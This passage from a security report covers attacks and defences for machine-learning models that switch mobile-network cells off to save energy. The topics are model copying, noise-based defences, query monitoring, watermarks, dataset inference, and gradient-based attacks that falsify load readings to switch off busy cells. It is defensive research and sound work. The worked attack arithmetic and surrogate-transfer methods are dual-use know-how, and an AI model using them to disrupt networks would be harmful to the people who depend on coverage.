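Accuracy can be a misleading measure of the honest user's loss. On the ten-category photographs, protecting the model lowered its accuracy only from 75% to 73% but changed 15% of its labels. Many of the changes must have replaced one wrong label with another, or corrected some errors while introducing others. Changing 15% of an energy-saving model's commands could matter a great deal, even if the share of correct commands barely changed.

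Lee and colleagues also tested copiers who knew about the defence. Building the same distortion into the surrogate gave 10% agreement, and training a second network to undo the distortion gave 22%. Ignoring the scores and using only the top label gave 78%. The defence therefore slowed copying only by leaving the copier with the top label, which an operator could also have done by withholding the scores.

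*Prediction Poisoning* has a more direct way of disrupting training. A neural network learns by repeatedly adjusting its weights in the direction that reduces its error. Orekondy and colleagues alter the scores so that this direction points as far as possible from the correct one. If u is the direction that the true scores would produce and a is the direction from the altered scores, they maximise

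‖a/‖a‖ − u/‖u‖‖²,

which grows with the angle between the two. For each query, the defence works in four steps:

1. Calculate the model's true scores.
2. Use a stand-in network to estimate how different scores would change a copier's weights.
3. Find the single answer that would push those weights furthest off course.
4. Move the scores toward that answer, as far as the limit on the honest user's loss allows.

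Suppose the true scores for three commands are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third command would mislead a copier most. Moving the scores a quarter of the way toward the third command gives 0.525, 0.15 and 0.325, so the first command still ranks highest. Moving them halfway gives 0.35, 0.1 and 0.55, and the model now gives the wrong command. A looser limit on how far the scores can move confuses the copier more but also produces more errors for everyone else.

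On handwritten digits, this defence reduced the accuracy of the strongest copying method from 99.1% to 69.8% and lowered the owner's accuracy by less than one point. Another method fell from 87.3% to 35.7%. On the bird pictures, the strongest method fell from 65.1% to 41.9%, and the owner lost 2 points. Random noise and training with differential privacy both had to reduce the owner's accuracy much more to achieve comparable protection. Asking about the same picture several times did not help the copier.

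The copier's best response was again to use only the top label. This could recover up to the surrogate's full original performance if the defence never changed that label. A version that sometimes changes it kept the surrogate's accuracy 9 points lower, but only because the owner accepted some wrong answers.

### Later defences and attacks

Some defences try to give wrong answers only to copiers. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2020) proposes one such defence. According to *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), it gives incorrect answers to inputs unlike the model's normal data and leaves ordinary inputs mostly unaffected. This makes sense for an online service, because a copier without suitable photographs may send unrelated or artificial ones.

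*Black-Box Dissector* presents an attack that uses only the top label, and tests it against adaptive misinformation and prediction poisoning. The tests also show that strengthening the defences can make the protected model less accurate. At the strongest setting of adaptive misinformation, its accuracy fell from 91.56% to 85.14%. Such a loss might be tolerable for sorting photographs, but in a mobile network it could mean several more wrong commands per sector every day.

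*MISLEADER* (2025) trains an imitation copier as part of the optimisation, while adjusting the protected model to stay useful and make that copier fail. The result is an ensemble, a group of models that share the work of answering. According to *Let Them Steal*, the ensemble responds inconsistently when extraction is suspected and accurately otherwise. ModelGuard, described in *JudgeStealer* (2026), instead limits how much information about the true outputs anyone could recover from the altered ones. It is meant to work even if the copier adapts to the defence.

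These defences work better against clever copiers than reverse sigmoid did, but they protect a different kind of model. An energy-saving model that gives only commands has no scores to distort. A copier who only watches the model sends no suspicious queries, because the inputs are the city's ordinary traffic, on which the model has to be right. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* describes another approach, training the model so that it is harder to copy. One such defence, MeCo, is designed to resist copiers who have no data and must invent their queries, but an rApp with access to the load counters has all the data it needs.

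### The price of noise in an energy-saving model

Noise in an energy-saving model's commands wastes electricity. Suppose a capacity cell saves 75 watt-hours (Wh) for every quarter-hour it sleeps. On the invented residential day in the previous section, capacity cell 1 sleeps for 24 quarter-hours and capacity cell 2 for 76, saving 7.5 kWh in total. If noise wrongly keeps each cell awake for 10% of those quarter-hours, the sector uses an extra 0.75 kWh that day.

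The next table applies this loss to the invented operator from earlier, which has 1,500 cells in its North region and 12,000 in total. Each sector has three cells, and electricity costs €0.20 per kWh.

| Area | Sectors | Energy lost per day | Energy lost per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sector | 1 | 0.75 kWh | 274 kWh | €55 |
| North region | 500 | 375 kWh | 137 MWh | €27,400 |
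| Whole network | 4,000 | 3,000 kWh | 1,095 MWh | €219,000 |

These figures assume that the noise only keeps cells awake. Noise that also put cells to sleep would do more to mislead someone copying the model. But at 20:30 in the residential example, it could leave about 43% of the sector's demand waiting or unserved, which no sensible operator would accept to protect a model.

One-sided noise is also easier for a copier to correct for, since a sleeping cell always reflects a genuine command. Observing whether a cell is awake or asleep conveys at most 1 bit of information. If 10% of sleep commands have no effect, the theoretical maximum falls to about 0.76 bits, so the copier needs roughly 31% more observations. A copier who would have collected 500 pairs from one sector in 5.2 days would need about 6.8 days to get the same information.

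If a stolen copy would cost the operator €1 million, spending €219,000 a year on noise would make sense only if it lowered the annual probability of theft by about 22 percentage points. An extra day and a half is very unlikely to lower it that much.

Putting cells to sleep after a random delay would waste less energy than adding noise. If each cell enters sleep mode once a day and the operator delays this by 15 minutes on average, the sector loses 150 Wh a day, a fifth of the loss from the noise. The delay would make it harder to tell at which loads cells go to sleep, but someone copying the model could correct for the average delay and would still learn the rest of the policy.

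### Why the action gives the answer away

An online service can alter the answer it sends to a customer without changing anything else. The energy-saving model's answer, however, is an instruction that a radio cell must carry out for the operator to save electricity. Encrypting the command or hiding it from other applications doesn't hide its effect.

People outside the operator can observe when a cell switches off completely. An active cell regularly broadcasts signals that let phones find it, and a nearby phone or radio receiver can record when these signals stop and return. Inside the operator's network, an rApp that reads the load counters can detect when a cell stops reporting. The only way to mislead either observer is to change what the cell does, which wastes electricity or worsens service.

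In Sánchez Collado's work, a simulated attacker extracted a model from the visible consequences of its decisions. The target was a system that detects attacks on control traffic in an electrical substation. The attacker knew what kinds of features the detector used and had access to the traffic, but did not read the detector's output. To get labels for a surrogate, the attacker sent harmless messages and noted whether an incident response followed, such as a network reset. The attacker then used explanation software on the surrogate to find which features mattered most.

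An observer outside the operator still lacks the load readings that led to each command, so the readings are the better thing to protect. If an application doesn't need them cell by cell, reducing their detail removes the input half of each training pair without changing any commands. The operator should reduce the detail only in the copy it shares, because the energy-saving model still needs accurate readings.

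Replacing the model with one that uses reinforcement learning would not avoid the problem, because its policy also has to switch real cells, and an attacker can learn to imitate the switching.

### Where perturbation works better

Load forecasts that an operator sells or shares are much easier to protect, because the operator can keep two versions. Its energy-saving system uses the exact forecast, while outsiders receive a rounded or slightly noisy one, so errors in the shared version don't affect which cells are switched on or off.

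Suppose a company buys hourly load forecasts for a district so that it can send large software updates when the network is quiet. It only needs to identify the four quietest hours of the day. Rounding the forecasts to the nearest 5 percentage points would make little difference to the company, because it could only affect the choice between hours with similar loads. If the forecasts for 03:00 and 04:00 were 13% and 16%, both would become 15%, and either hour would be a good time for the updates.

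Query caps also work here, since the buyer has to request forecasts. The operator should fix the noise for each district and hour, so that repeated requests return the same figure. It should also give every buyer the same noisy figure. If the noise were independent for each buyer, 25 buyers could average their forecasts and reduce it to a fifth. Giving each buyer different noise can, however, help trace a leak, as some watermarks do.

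The same approach suits the radio analytics that outside customers receive through the Y1 interface, if they don't need exact values. Gajjar and colleagues warn that a malicious Y1 customer could use live data to train a surrogate. Rounding is a reasonable precaution for a customer who wants to know roughly how busy an area is, but it may be unacceptable to one who uses the data to adjust video quality every few seconds.

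*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) stresses that noise must be calibrated carefully so that it disrupts copying without making the model much less useful. An operator can calibrate it by repeating the copying test on the altered outputs. The test should include a copier who ignores the scores, one who averages repeated or similar answers, and one who has learned from examples to undo the distortion. The operator can then compare how closely the best surrogate matches the original model with how much the noise harms honest users. It should measure that harm in terms that matter to the user. For a buyer of forecasts, that might be the number of updates sent at a busy time. For the energy-saving model, it is kilowatt-hours and unserved demand.

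## Detecting copying and proving ownership

An operator that can't prevent copying may still detect it in its logs. If a suspiciously similar product appears later, the model's owner, whether the operator or the vendor, may be able to show that it is a copy.

### Monitoring queries

Research on detection began with online services, where the provider sees every query. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, looked for unnatural patterns in the distances between one customer's queries. Distances between ordinary inputs roughly follow a bell-shaped normal distribution. A copier who invents queries often changes them in fixed steps, so certain distances occur far too often. The detector works like this:

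1. Measure how far each new query is from the most similar earlier query that received the same answer.
2. Once there are more than 100 distances, discard any that lie over three standard deviations from the average.
3. Calculate the Shapiro-Wilk statistic, which is close to 1 for a normal distribution and lower for other shapes.
4. Raise an alarm if the statistic falls below a chosen threshold.

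PRADA detected one attack on a model that reads handwritten digits after 120 queries and another after 5,560, with no false alarms. On a road-sign model, it missed one attack until the researchers raised the threshold, which then caused many false alarms when they simulated a car photographing the same sign as it approached. Load readings would probably cause false alarms too, because consecutive inputs to the energy-saving model are nearly identical.

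Juuti and colleagues also found that a copier who knows about PRADA can evade it by adding dummy queries, but must then send 4 to 11 times as many queries in total. Later copying methods evaded PRADA without dummy queries. *ES Attack* (2020) tested PRADA on 300,000 synthetic images from its own copying method, and PRADA flagged none of them. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA also misses copiers who send real pictures from an unrelated collection.

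None of this detects an rApp that copies the energy-saving model from shared data, since it sends no queries.

### What the logs can show

The platform can instead record what each application reads. In *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks*, Katsis, Karim and Bertino (2025) call for continuous monitoring and precise limits on what xApps and rApps may do. An engineer can compare an application's log with its task. The next table makes this comparison for the forecasting rApp from the earlier example, which reads the load of 1,500 cells every 15 minutes.

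| Log entry | Normal for this rApp | Possible sign of copying |
|---|---|---|
| Type of data | Load counters | Cell states or switching commands |
| Amount | 144,000 readings a day | 5.8 million in one day, or 40 days of history |
| Area | North region | Other regions |
| Outgoing traffic | Forecasts | Raw readings sent to an outside server |

A subscription to cell states is the clearest sign of copying, because the rApp can forecast load without them. To detect one, the operator needs a log that records the application, the type of data, the cells and the period requested, not just that the request was approved. The operator should also store the log where the application's vendor cannot edit it and keep it for years, since a rival product may appear long after the copying.

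Logs show only that an application had the opportunity to copy the model. A vendor might say it was testing whether cell states improve its forecasts, and this could be true. A careful attacker can also avoid leaving any of the signs in the table by inferring which cells are asleep from gaps in their load readings. Even then, the logs narrow the suspects to those who had the necessary data.

### Watermarks

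A *watermark* is a set of secret input-output pairs that the owner trains into a model. If a suspect model gives the same unusual outputs for those inputs, it is probably a copy.

There appears to be no published test of a watermark, or of any other ownership test, on a mobile-network model. The closest match is an experiment by Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*. They mainly study a lightweight alternative to neural networks, but they include ordinary neural networks for comparison. One of their tasks uses smartphone motion-sensor data and has six possible answers, as many as the energy-saving model has commands. Their method has five steps:

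1. Use a secret key to generate 50 strange inputs and a random answer for each.
2. Publish a timestamped hash, a short code that commits the owner to these pairs without revealing them.
3. Train the model on its normal data plus repeated copies of the pairs, which amount to about 1% of that data.
4. Submit the 50 inputs to the suspect model and count the matching answers.
5. Calculate how likely an unrelated model would be to match at least that many.

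The neural network for the six-answer task learned all 50 pairs, and its accuracy on ordinary data fell by only 0.01 percentage points.

### The chance of a false accusation

Suppose the owner uses 10 secret pairs, and an honest rival's model gives each of the six commands with equal probability, independently for each input. The chance of at least m matches is

P(M ≥ m) = Σ C(10, j) (1/6)ʲ (5/6)¹⁰⁻ʲ, summed from j = m to 10.

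| Matches out of 10 | Chance for an honest model |
|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1.5% |
| 6 or more | 0.24% |
| 7 or more | 0.027% |
| 8 or more | 0.0019% |
| All 10 | 1 in 60 million |

However, a sensible energy-saving model does not choose all commands equally often. On the invented day used earlier, "activate capacity cell 1" made up 46% of commands. If the owner had picked that command for all 10 pairs, an uncopied model that gave it 46% of the time would match them all with a probability of 0.46¹⁰, or about 1 in 2,400. The inputs may not be independent either. If all 10 are similar, an uncopied model will probably give the same command for each, and the chance of 10 matches could approach 46%.

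Poursiami and colleagues avoid both problems by drawing the secret answers at random. Each random answer has a one-in-six chance of matching an honest model's command, whatever that command is. With 50 pairs, an honest model matches about 8 on average, and requiring at least 18 matches keeps the chance of a false accusation below 0.1%. They checked the calculation by testing models against unrelated keys, 36,000 times for each task. On the six-answer task, 0.056% of these tests reached 18 matches, close to the calculated 0.077%.

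An owner who tests many products needs a stricter threshold. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% per test, checking 200 products that aren't copies gives an 18% chance of wrongly flagging at least one. *WGLE* (2025), which proposes a watermark for models of networks and other graphs, argues that any false-positive rate above zero can undermine an ownership claim. No statistical test can reach zero, but an owner can make the rate extremely small by using more pairs.

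### Which watermarks survive

Watermarks work well against file theft. In the six-answer experiment, the neural network still matched all 50 secret pairs after the thief had trained it further on new data, and also after the thief had added a rival watermark. In the second case, the timestamps would show which watermark came first. A vendor could give each operator a model with different secret pairs, so that it could tell from a stolen file which operator's copy had leaked.

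Extraction removed the same watermark completely. The surrogate agreed with the original on 91% of ordinary inputs but matched only 7.7 of the 50 watermark pairs on average, which is no better than chance. The copier had trained it on the original's answers to ordinary inputs, so it never learned the watermark pairs.

Models that control something have the same weakness. In *Sequential Triggers for Watermarking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Behzadan (2019) trained a pole-balancing model to respond recognisably to a secret sequence of states. *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (2020) tested a watermark of this general type and found that a replicated model behaved quite differently from the original in the environment used to check for the watermark.

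Some newer watermarks survive extraction. *Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested four existing watermarks on a photograph classifier. In the copies, two of them, EWE and MEA-Defender, still worked on about 99% of the secret inputs. Blend worked on about 40%, and MBW on 10%, the same as in a model without the watermark. EWE and MEA-Defender make the network process secret and ordinary inputs in similar ways, so a copy that learns to handle the ordinary inputs tends to learn the watermark too. This can lower the original model's accuracy, which was 86% with MEA-Defender and 94% without a watermark.

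Xiao and colleagues then showed that a thief can remove these watermarks by retraining the stolen model on distorted inputs with random labels and a small set of normal data. The attack cut EWE's success rate by 91 percentage points but the model's accuracy by only about half a point. They also designed a tougher watermark, which trains the model to put varied, unrelated inputs into one class. It scored between 81% and 97% in extracted copies, and between 65% and 89% after the removal attack. One of the reported results is below the 70% minimum stated in the paper's abstract.

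In recommendation systems, a watermark survives copying better if it fits the model's normal task. *Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that a watermark based on unusual inputs fell to a 0% success rate in the copied model, while one built into how the model ranks items kept 95.9%.

### Choosing pairs for an energy-saving model

Strange inputs are the safest choice for an energy-saving model, because the secret command takes effect only if the input occurs. The owner could use loads that jump between 0% and 100% at every reading, which real traffic almost never does. But random answers will sometimes include "deactivate both", so someone who learned the pairs and could write to the load data could use them to switch off cells. The secret key therefore needs as much protection as the model. A rival product that checks for false input data might also reject the owner's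 test inputs as implausible.

A copier who only watches the model will never see its responses to such inputs. A watermark can carry over to that copier's surrogate only if it affects decisions on real traffic, which means switching real cells on or off. *FLARE* (2023) describes an earlier watermark for reinforcement-learning models that uses "damage-free" states, in which the secret response doesn't harm performance. The equivalent here would be the low loads of quiet nights, when waking a cell does not affect users.

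The key could randomly assign one of two answers, "activate capacity cell 1" or "activate capacity cell 2", to each of 50 quiet-night patterns. With two possible answers instead of six, a model that was not copied has at most a 50% chance of matching each assigned answer, so the owner needs 37 matches rather than 18 to keep the chance of a false accusation below 0.1%. If the assigned answers affected one decision per sector per day and kept one cell on for an extra 15 minutes, the hypothetical 4,000-sector network would waste 300 kWh a day, or about €22,000 of electricity a year.

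Nobody seems to have tested whether a surrogate would copy such rare commands. It might treat them as noise and learn the usual command instead. *Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems* suggests that this happened to the watermark that failed. Before paying for the electricity, the owner should run the copying test on a watermarked model and count how many pairs the surrogate reproduces.

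*A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) describes a way to check who owns a robot's model from the robot's action commands alone. The check uses a hidden link between those commands and the random seed that produced them. The example energy-saving model always gives the same command for the same loads, so it has no random seed for this method to use.

### Dataset inference

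*Dataset inference* requires no change to the model. Training tends to push a model's decision boundaries, the points where its answer changes, away from the examples it learned from. A copy may inherit some of this extra distance even if the copier never saw the training data. Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021), in *Dataset Inference*, test for it in four steps:

1. Take some private training examples and some comparable public examples that the owner's model has never seen.
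2. Change each example in a random direction, a little at a time, until the owner's model gives a different answer. Record the distance, and repeat for 30 random changes.
3. Train a small scoring model to distinguish private from public examples by these distances.
4. Measure the same distances on the suspect model, score them, and compare the average scores of the two groups.

For the energy-saving model, an example would be a set of load readings, and the distance would be how much they can change before the command does. Maini and colleagues compare the averages with a one-sided t-test. With m examples in each group, its statistic is

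t = (average public score − average private score) / √((s₁² + s₂²)/m),

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two groups. Private examples should score lower, so a large t suggests copying. If the difference is too small, the result is "inconclusive" rather than "innocent".

With only 10 private examples, the test detected a surrogate trained on the answers of a ten-category photograph classifier (p-value about 10⁻⁴). It was much weaker on a similar surrogate for 100 categories (p-value about 0.1). It didn't flag an independent model in either case. Testing 100 examples takes up to 30,000 queries, but an rApp that controls one sector makes only 96 decisions a day, on loads that the owner can't choose. The owner would therefore need to run the rival's product in a laboratory.

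### When honest models look alike

A low p-value in dataset inference shows that the suspect model treats private and public examples differently, but not that it is a copy. In *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) split a photograph collection in half and trained a separate model on each half. Although the models had no training examples in common, the test flagged one as a stolen copy of the other, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁸. Using more private examples strengthened the false positive. *MOVE* (2022) reports a similar experiment in which dataset inference was wrong in every case.

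The test can also miss theft. Szyller and colleagues trained a model on the victim's own data, using deliberately altered examples to make its answers more stable. The test did not detect this model, although the model's accuracy fell from 92% to 86%.

False accusations of copying are a serious risk for energy-saving models. Szyller and colleagues warn that companies working on the same narrow problem may well use data from the same distribution. City traffic follows much the same daily pattern everywhere, and two vendors may even have trained, with permission, on the same operator's load counters, in which case the data isn't private to either. High agreement between two models also proves little about copying, since two good models should both put cells to sleep on a quiet night.

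Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CREDIT*, offer mathematical limits on both kinds of error. They add noise to the owner's model and measure how much information its internal representations share with those of the suspect. If the true amount is I and the threshold for an accusation is τ, the chance of missing a real copy is at most

exp(−2n(I − τ)²/C²),

where n is the number of test inputs and C is a constant. A similar limit applies to false accusations. But Shen and colleagues define an independent model as one trained on *unrelated* data. If an honest rival's model shares more information than the threshold because it learned from similar traffic, extra test inputs will only make the false accusation more certain. The method also requires access to the inside of the rival's model, which a rival is unlikely to grant voluntarily.

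Comparing the suspect model with independently trained models helps to guard against this mistake. *Membership is Ownership* (2026), which concerns image generators, requires evidence that the suspect model has memorised the owner's private data and that the owner's model reproduces that data significantly better than public reference models do. The owner of an energy-saving model could train several reference models on other data and count how many of the original model's known mistakes each one repeats. If each repeats at most 6 out of 40 and the suspect model repeats 33, similar training data is a much less likely explanation.

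The accuser could also be dishonest, a problem that *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) examines. In dataset inference, the accuser selects the private examples and trains the scoring model, and could adjust both to get the desired result. Publishing a timestamped hash of the examples, the scoring model and the threshold before the rival's product appears would prevent this. A vendor that wants to use any of these tests should also ensure that its contracts with operators and partners let a neutral examiner run a disputed model on inputs the examiner chooses.

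## Testing whether false inputs can switch off the wrong cells

An attacker with a good surrogate can use it to search for harmful load readings without leaving a trace in the operator's network. The operator can run the same search on recorded loads to find out how much the readings must change before the energy-saving model switches off a busy cell.

### Targeted and untargeted evasion

As before, x stands for the true load readings, δ for the attacker's changes and ε for the budget that limits them. An untargeted attack succeeds if f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), while a targeted attack succeeds only if f(x + δ) = t, where t is the command the attacker has chosen.

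If a model has only two possible answers, causing any wrong answer is the same as causing a specific one. The power-saving rApp has six commands, and some wrong ones do no harm. At the evening peak, "activate capacity cell 1" changes nothing if both capacity cells are already on, whereas "deactivate both" overloads the sector. Gajjar and colleagues therefore used targeted attacks on the rApp, trying to make it issue specific wrong commands.

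A load forecaster predicts a number, so an attacker has no wrong category to aim for. *Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks* (2025), which uses 5G data, describes evading regression models as pushing the prediction as far as possible above or below the true value. An attacker who wants to switch off busy cells would try to make the forecast too low.

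To find δ, the attacker uses the same mathematics that trains the model. Training measures the model's error with a loss function J and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Evasion leaves the weights alone and adjusts the inputs to increase it. The simplest technique, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), sets

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ).

The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the change in error as each reading rises. FGSM moves every reading up or down by the full budget ε, in whichever direction increases the error. In a targeted attack, J measures the distance from the command the attacker wants, so the attacker moves the readings in the direction that reduces J. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in smaller steps, recalculating the gradient each time and keeping the total change within ε. Other techniques, such as DeepFool, have no fixed budget and try to find the smallest change that alters the command.

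### A rule simple enough to check by hand

Suppose a rule puts capacity cell 2 to sleep when the reported loads of a sector's three cells add up to less than 80%. At 20:30 in the residential example, the loads are 48%, 66% and 61%, a total of 175%, so the attacker has to hide 95 percentage points of load. The next table shows how far each reading must fall, depending on which ones the attacker can change. It also covers a later moment when the loads are 40%, 30% and 20%.

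| Readings the attacker can change | At 20:30 (total 175%) | Later (total 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| All three cells | 32 points each | 3.4 points each |
| Both capacity cells | 48 points each | 5.1 points each |
| Capacity cell 2 only | Impossible | 10.1 points |

An attacker who controls only capacity cell 2's report can't get that cell switched off at 20:30, because even a reading of zero leaves a total of 114%. In the later case, small changes are enough but do little harm, because the other two cells can easily carry a total of 90% and the rule would soon have put capacity cell 2 to sleep anyway.

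For any rule that compares a weighted sum s = Σwᵢxᵢ with a threshold T, the smallest equal change that reaches the threshold is

ε = |s − T| / Σ|wᵢ|.

The sum in the denominator ignores the signs of the weights, so rules that react to trends can be fragile. Suppose another rule forecasts a cell's load by extending its latest change:

forecast = latest + 2 × (latest − previous) = 3 × latest − 2 × previous.

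The rule puts the cell to sleep if the forecast is 40% or lower. If the load rises from 58% to 60%, the forecast is 64%, so the attacker must lower it by 24 points. The absolute values of the weights add up to 5, so changing each reading by only 24/5 = 4.8 points is enough. If the attacker reports 62.8% and then 55.2%, the load appears to fall, the forecast drops to 40%, and the rule switches off a cell that is actually at 60% load.

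A neural network that takes 12 readings per cell can learn to react to trends in a similar way. Its sensitivity to each reading depends on the input, but the gradient gives those sensitivities near any particular input.

### From the surrogate to the original

A black-box attacker can't calculate the original model's gradient, so they calculate the surrogate's gradient and use it to choose changes to the original's inputs. This works if those changes move both models' outputs in the same direction.

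Suppose the original is a linear rule with weights wᵢ and the surrogate has weights vᵢ. The changes that lower the surrogate's score most will lower the original's score by

ε Σ wᵢ · sign(vᵢ).

Only the signs of the surrogate's weights matter here. A surrogate that learned 2.5 × latest − 1.5 × previous would give exactly the right changes for attacking the trend rule, even though both its weights are wrong.

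Now suppose the surrogate learned to average the last two readings. Successive loads are usually close together, so this average is usually close to the trend forecast, and the two rules nearly always give the same command. But an attacker relying on the average would lower both readings. Lowering each by 5 points cuts the original's forecast only from 64% to 59%, while lowering the latest reading by 5 points and raising the previous one by 5 would cut it to 39%. A surrogate can therefore agree with the original on almost all ordinary traffic and still be a poor guide to its weaknesses.

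### One change for many cells

A universal perturbation u has to work on most inputs without recalculation. Gajjar and colleagues state two conditions:

‖u‖ ≤ ε and Pr[f(x + u) ≠ f(x)] ≥ 1 − ζ.

ζ is the share of inputs on which the attack may fail, so ζ = 0.2 requires errors on at least 80% of them. Their method goes through a set of recorded inputs. Whenever the current u fails to alter a command, the method finds the smallest additional change that does, adds it to u and trims the result to fit the budget. It repeats this until enough of the inputs produce errors. In the targeted version, the model has to give command t.

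One change to the inputs can mislead a model at many different loads. A linear rule has the same weights for every input, so the best direction of change is also the same. A neural network's gradient varies between inputs, but often little enough that a single compromise direction works.

A universal perturbation is faster than attacking inputs one by one because the attacker only has to add the same numbers to every input. With the DenseNet surrogate, attacking 500 of the rApp's inputs individually with PGD took 29.75 minutes, or about 3.6 seconds each. At that rate, an attacker could alter the inputs of about 250 sectors in each 15-minute cycle and would need about four hours for the invented operator's 4,000 sectors, though more computers would shorten this.

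Applications on the fast controller have to act within a second. In tests on an interference detector there, computing one FGSM perturbation took 1.4 seconds with a MobileNet surrogate, so 64.5% of the inputs reached the detector unaltered. With a DenseNet surrogate it took 4 seconds, and 87.5% of the inputs were unaltered. A universal perturbation avoids this delay because the attacker computes it in advance.

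### Results on the power-saving rApp

Gajjar and colleagues computed a targeted universal perturbation on each of their surrogates and used it to attack the power-saving rApp, with load data from the city-scale network. In each pair of figures below, the first is the percentage of attempts that produced the attacker's chosen command, and the second is the percentage that produced any wrong command. The Base row is the white-box comparison, in which the attacker works from the power-saving model itself.

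| Model used to compute the attack | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.8 / 15.4 | 18.7 / 33.1 | 41.2 / 66.4 | 52.4 / 79.2 | 78.6 / 95.3 |
| MobileNet | 1.2 / 7.5 | 14.6 / 25.2 | 11.4 / 34.6 | 20.9 / 49.8 | 68.8 / 90.0 |
| ResNet | 3.3 / 6.1 | 1.4 / 16.1 | 37.6 / 58.5 | 30.2 / 59.1 | 59.1 / 89.6 |
| DenseNet | 6.0 / 12.2 | 1.7 / 16.6 | 0.0 / 23.2 | 44.6 / 69.7 | 32.4 / 63.8 |
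| Single layer | 5.9 / 8.9 | 14.5 / 25.1 | 18.6 / 56.0 | 20.0 / 57.6 | 32.7 / 68.5 |

At the largest budget, attacks using the best surrogate reached 69% targeted success, fairly close to the white-box attack's 79%. At the smallest budget, attacks using any surrogate reached at most 6%, and the white-box attack reached only 9%.

A larger budget did not always help the attacker. DenseNet's targeted success fell from 1.7% to zero when the budget doubled from 0.1 to 0.2. Gajjar and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which keeps altered readings within the valid range. For example, a load of 11% can't fall by 20 points, so the model doesn't receive the pattern the attacker calculated.

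A surrogate's agreement with the rApp was a poor predictor of its success. DenseNet agreed with the rApp 99.4% of the time and the single layer only 84.5%, yet at ε = 0.5 the two did about equally well. The cloning procedure selects the surrogate with the highest agreement, so an attacker who followed it without knowing the original's architecture would have chosen ResNet and achieved 59% targeted success at ε = 0.5. To reach the headline figure of 69%, the attacker would have had to guess that MobileNet would do better, or try several perturbations on the live model and risk discovery.

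Even a 6% success rate could matter when one perturbation covers a whole network, because across 4,000 sectors it would produce about 240 wrong commands of the attacker's choice in every cycle. Many of these would probably do little damage because they would occur where loads were already close to a threshold, as in the total-load example. Gajjar and colleagues do not break down the results by hour, so the success rate on busy evenings could be higher or lower than the average.

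### What the budgets mean in PRB utilisation

Gajjar and colleagues do not state the scale of the rApp's inputs. If it runs from 0 to 1, as is common for utilisation, ε = 0.05 lets each reading change by up to five percentage points and ε = 0.5 by up to 50. The next table applies these limits to the 20:30 peak.

| ε | Lowest report for a cell at 66% | Lowest reported total (true total 175%) |
|---|---|---|
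| 0.05 | 61% | 160% |
| 0.1 | 56% | 145% |
| 0.2 | 46% | 115% |
| 0.3 | 36% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 27% |

The rule that puts a cell to sleep when the total is below 80% would resist the attack at ε = 0.3 but fail at 0.5. At the largest budget, the attacker can make the evening peak look like the middle of the night, and any model that saves energy at night will then put the cells to sleep. The 69% success rate is therefore mainly evidence of what happens when nobody protects the load data, and the results at smaller budgets are better evidence about the model itself.

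Not every reading changes by the full 50 points, partly because of clipping. For MobileNet at ε = 0.5, the average distance between true and altered inputs was 1.157. If that distance were spread evenly over 36 readings, each would change by about 19 points (1.157/√36), or less if the input also includes neighbouring cells. An error of 19 points is still large for a load counter.

The readings may instead have been divided by their standard deviation before training, as some developers do. If the standard deviation were 20 percentage points, ε = 0.5 would mean a change of only 10 points, and the same results would be much more alarming. The clipping to a valid range makes the 0-to-1 scale more likely, but an operator repeating the test should express budgets in percentage points.

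### The emulator test

To measure the effect on users, Gajjar and colleagues ran the rApp on their emulated base station. Each of its three coverage cells served 10 phones, while the number on each of its six capacity cells varied between 0 and 55. According to their slides, the traffic was mostly downloads, some steady and some rising to a peak and then falling.

The attack put two of the six capacity cells to sleep during peak use. The phones on those cells moved to the overlapping coverage cells, and total download throughput dropped suddenly. Gajjar and colleagues show the drop in a graph but do not give a percentage. If a full capacity cell sent all 55 of its phones to one coverage cell, that coverage cell would serve 65 phones instead of 10. If both sleeping cells were in the same sector, the coverage cell would serve 120.

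The test confirms that a wrong command passes through the management system and harms service without any further action by the attacker. It does not show how long an attacker could keep the cells switched off. Once these cells are off, the coverage cell's load jumps, and true readings in the next cycle would normally make the model switch them back on.

Hiding that jump may be easier than causing the shutdown. PRB utilisation measures how full a cell is but not how much demand it turns away, so in the residential example the coverage cell can report at most 100%, even though demand is 175%. Under the total-load rule, the attacker then has to lower one cell's reading by just over 20 points to keep capacity cell 2 asleep, compared with 32 points in each of three cells to switch it off.

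### Who could make these changes

The attack on the rApp alters its whole input. An attacker whose application cleans load data for other rApps could do that, but a company running neighbouring cells could change only its own cells' reports. The published success rates therefore apply to the first attacker and probably overstate how often the company would succeed.

Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues (2025), in *KPI Poisoning*, examine two other routes, both to the fast controller. An attacker could forge reports on the link from the base station or take over the base station itself. They call this poisoning, but it is evasion because the false values arrive while the model is in use. They consider six uses of the controller and rate the severity of an attack as high for energy saving, because switching off a group of cells could leave an area without coverage, and for traffic steering,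 because it is critical to controlling the network. They based these ratings on reasoning about each use, not on an attack on an energy-saving model.

Radio interference can also alter some models' inputs without access to data. *Rogue Cell* (Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues, 2025) cites tests on a model that assigns phones to cells, in which jamming reduced coverage by up to 25% and calculated changes to the inputs reduced it by up to 50%. Jamming is less suited to making a busy cell look empty, because it forces phones and base stations to repeat transmissions, which would tend to raise PRB utilisation.

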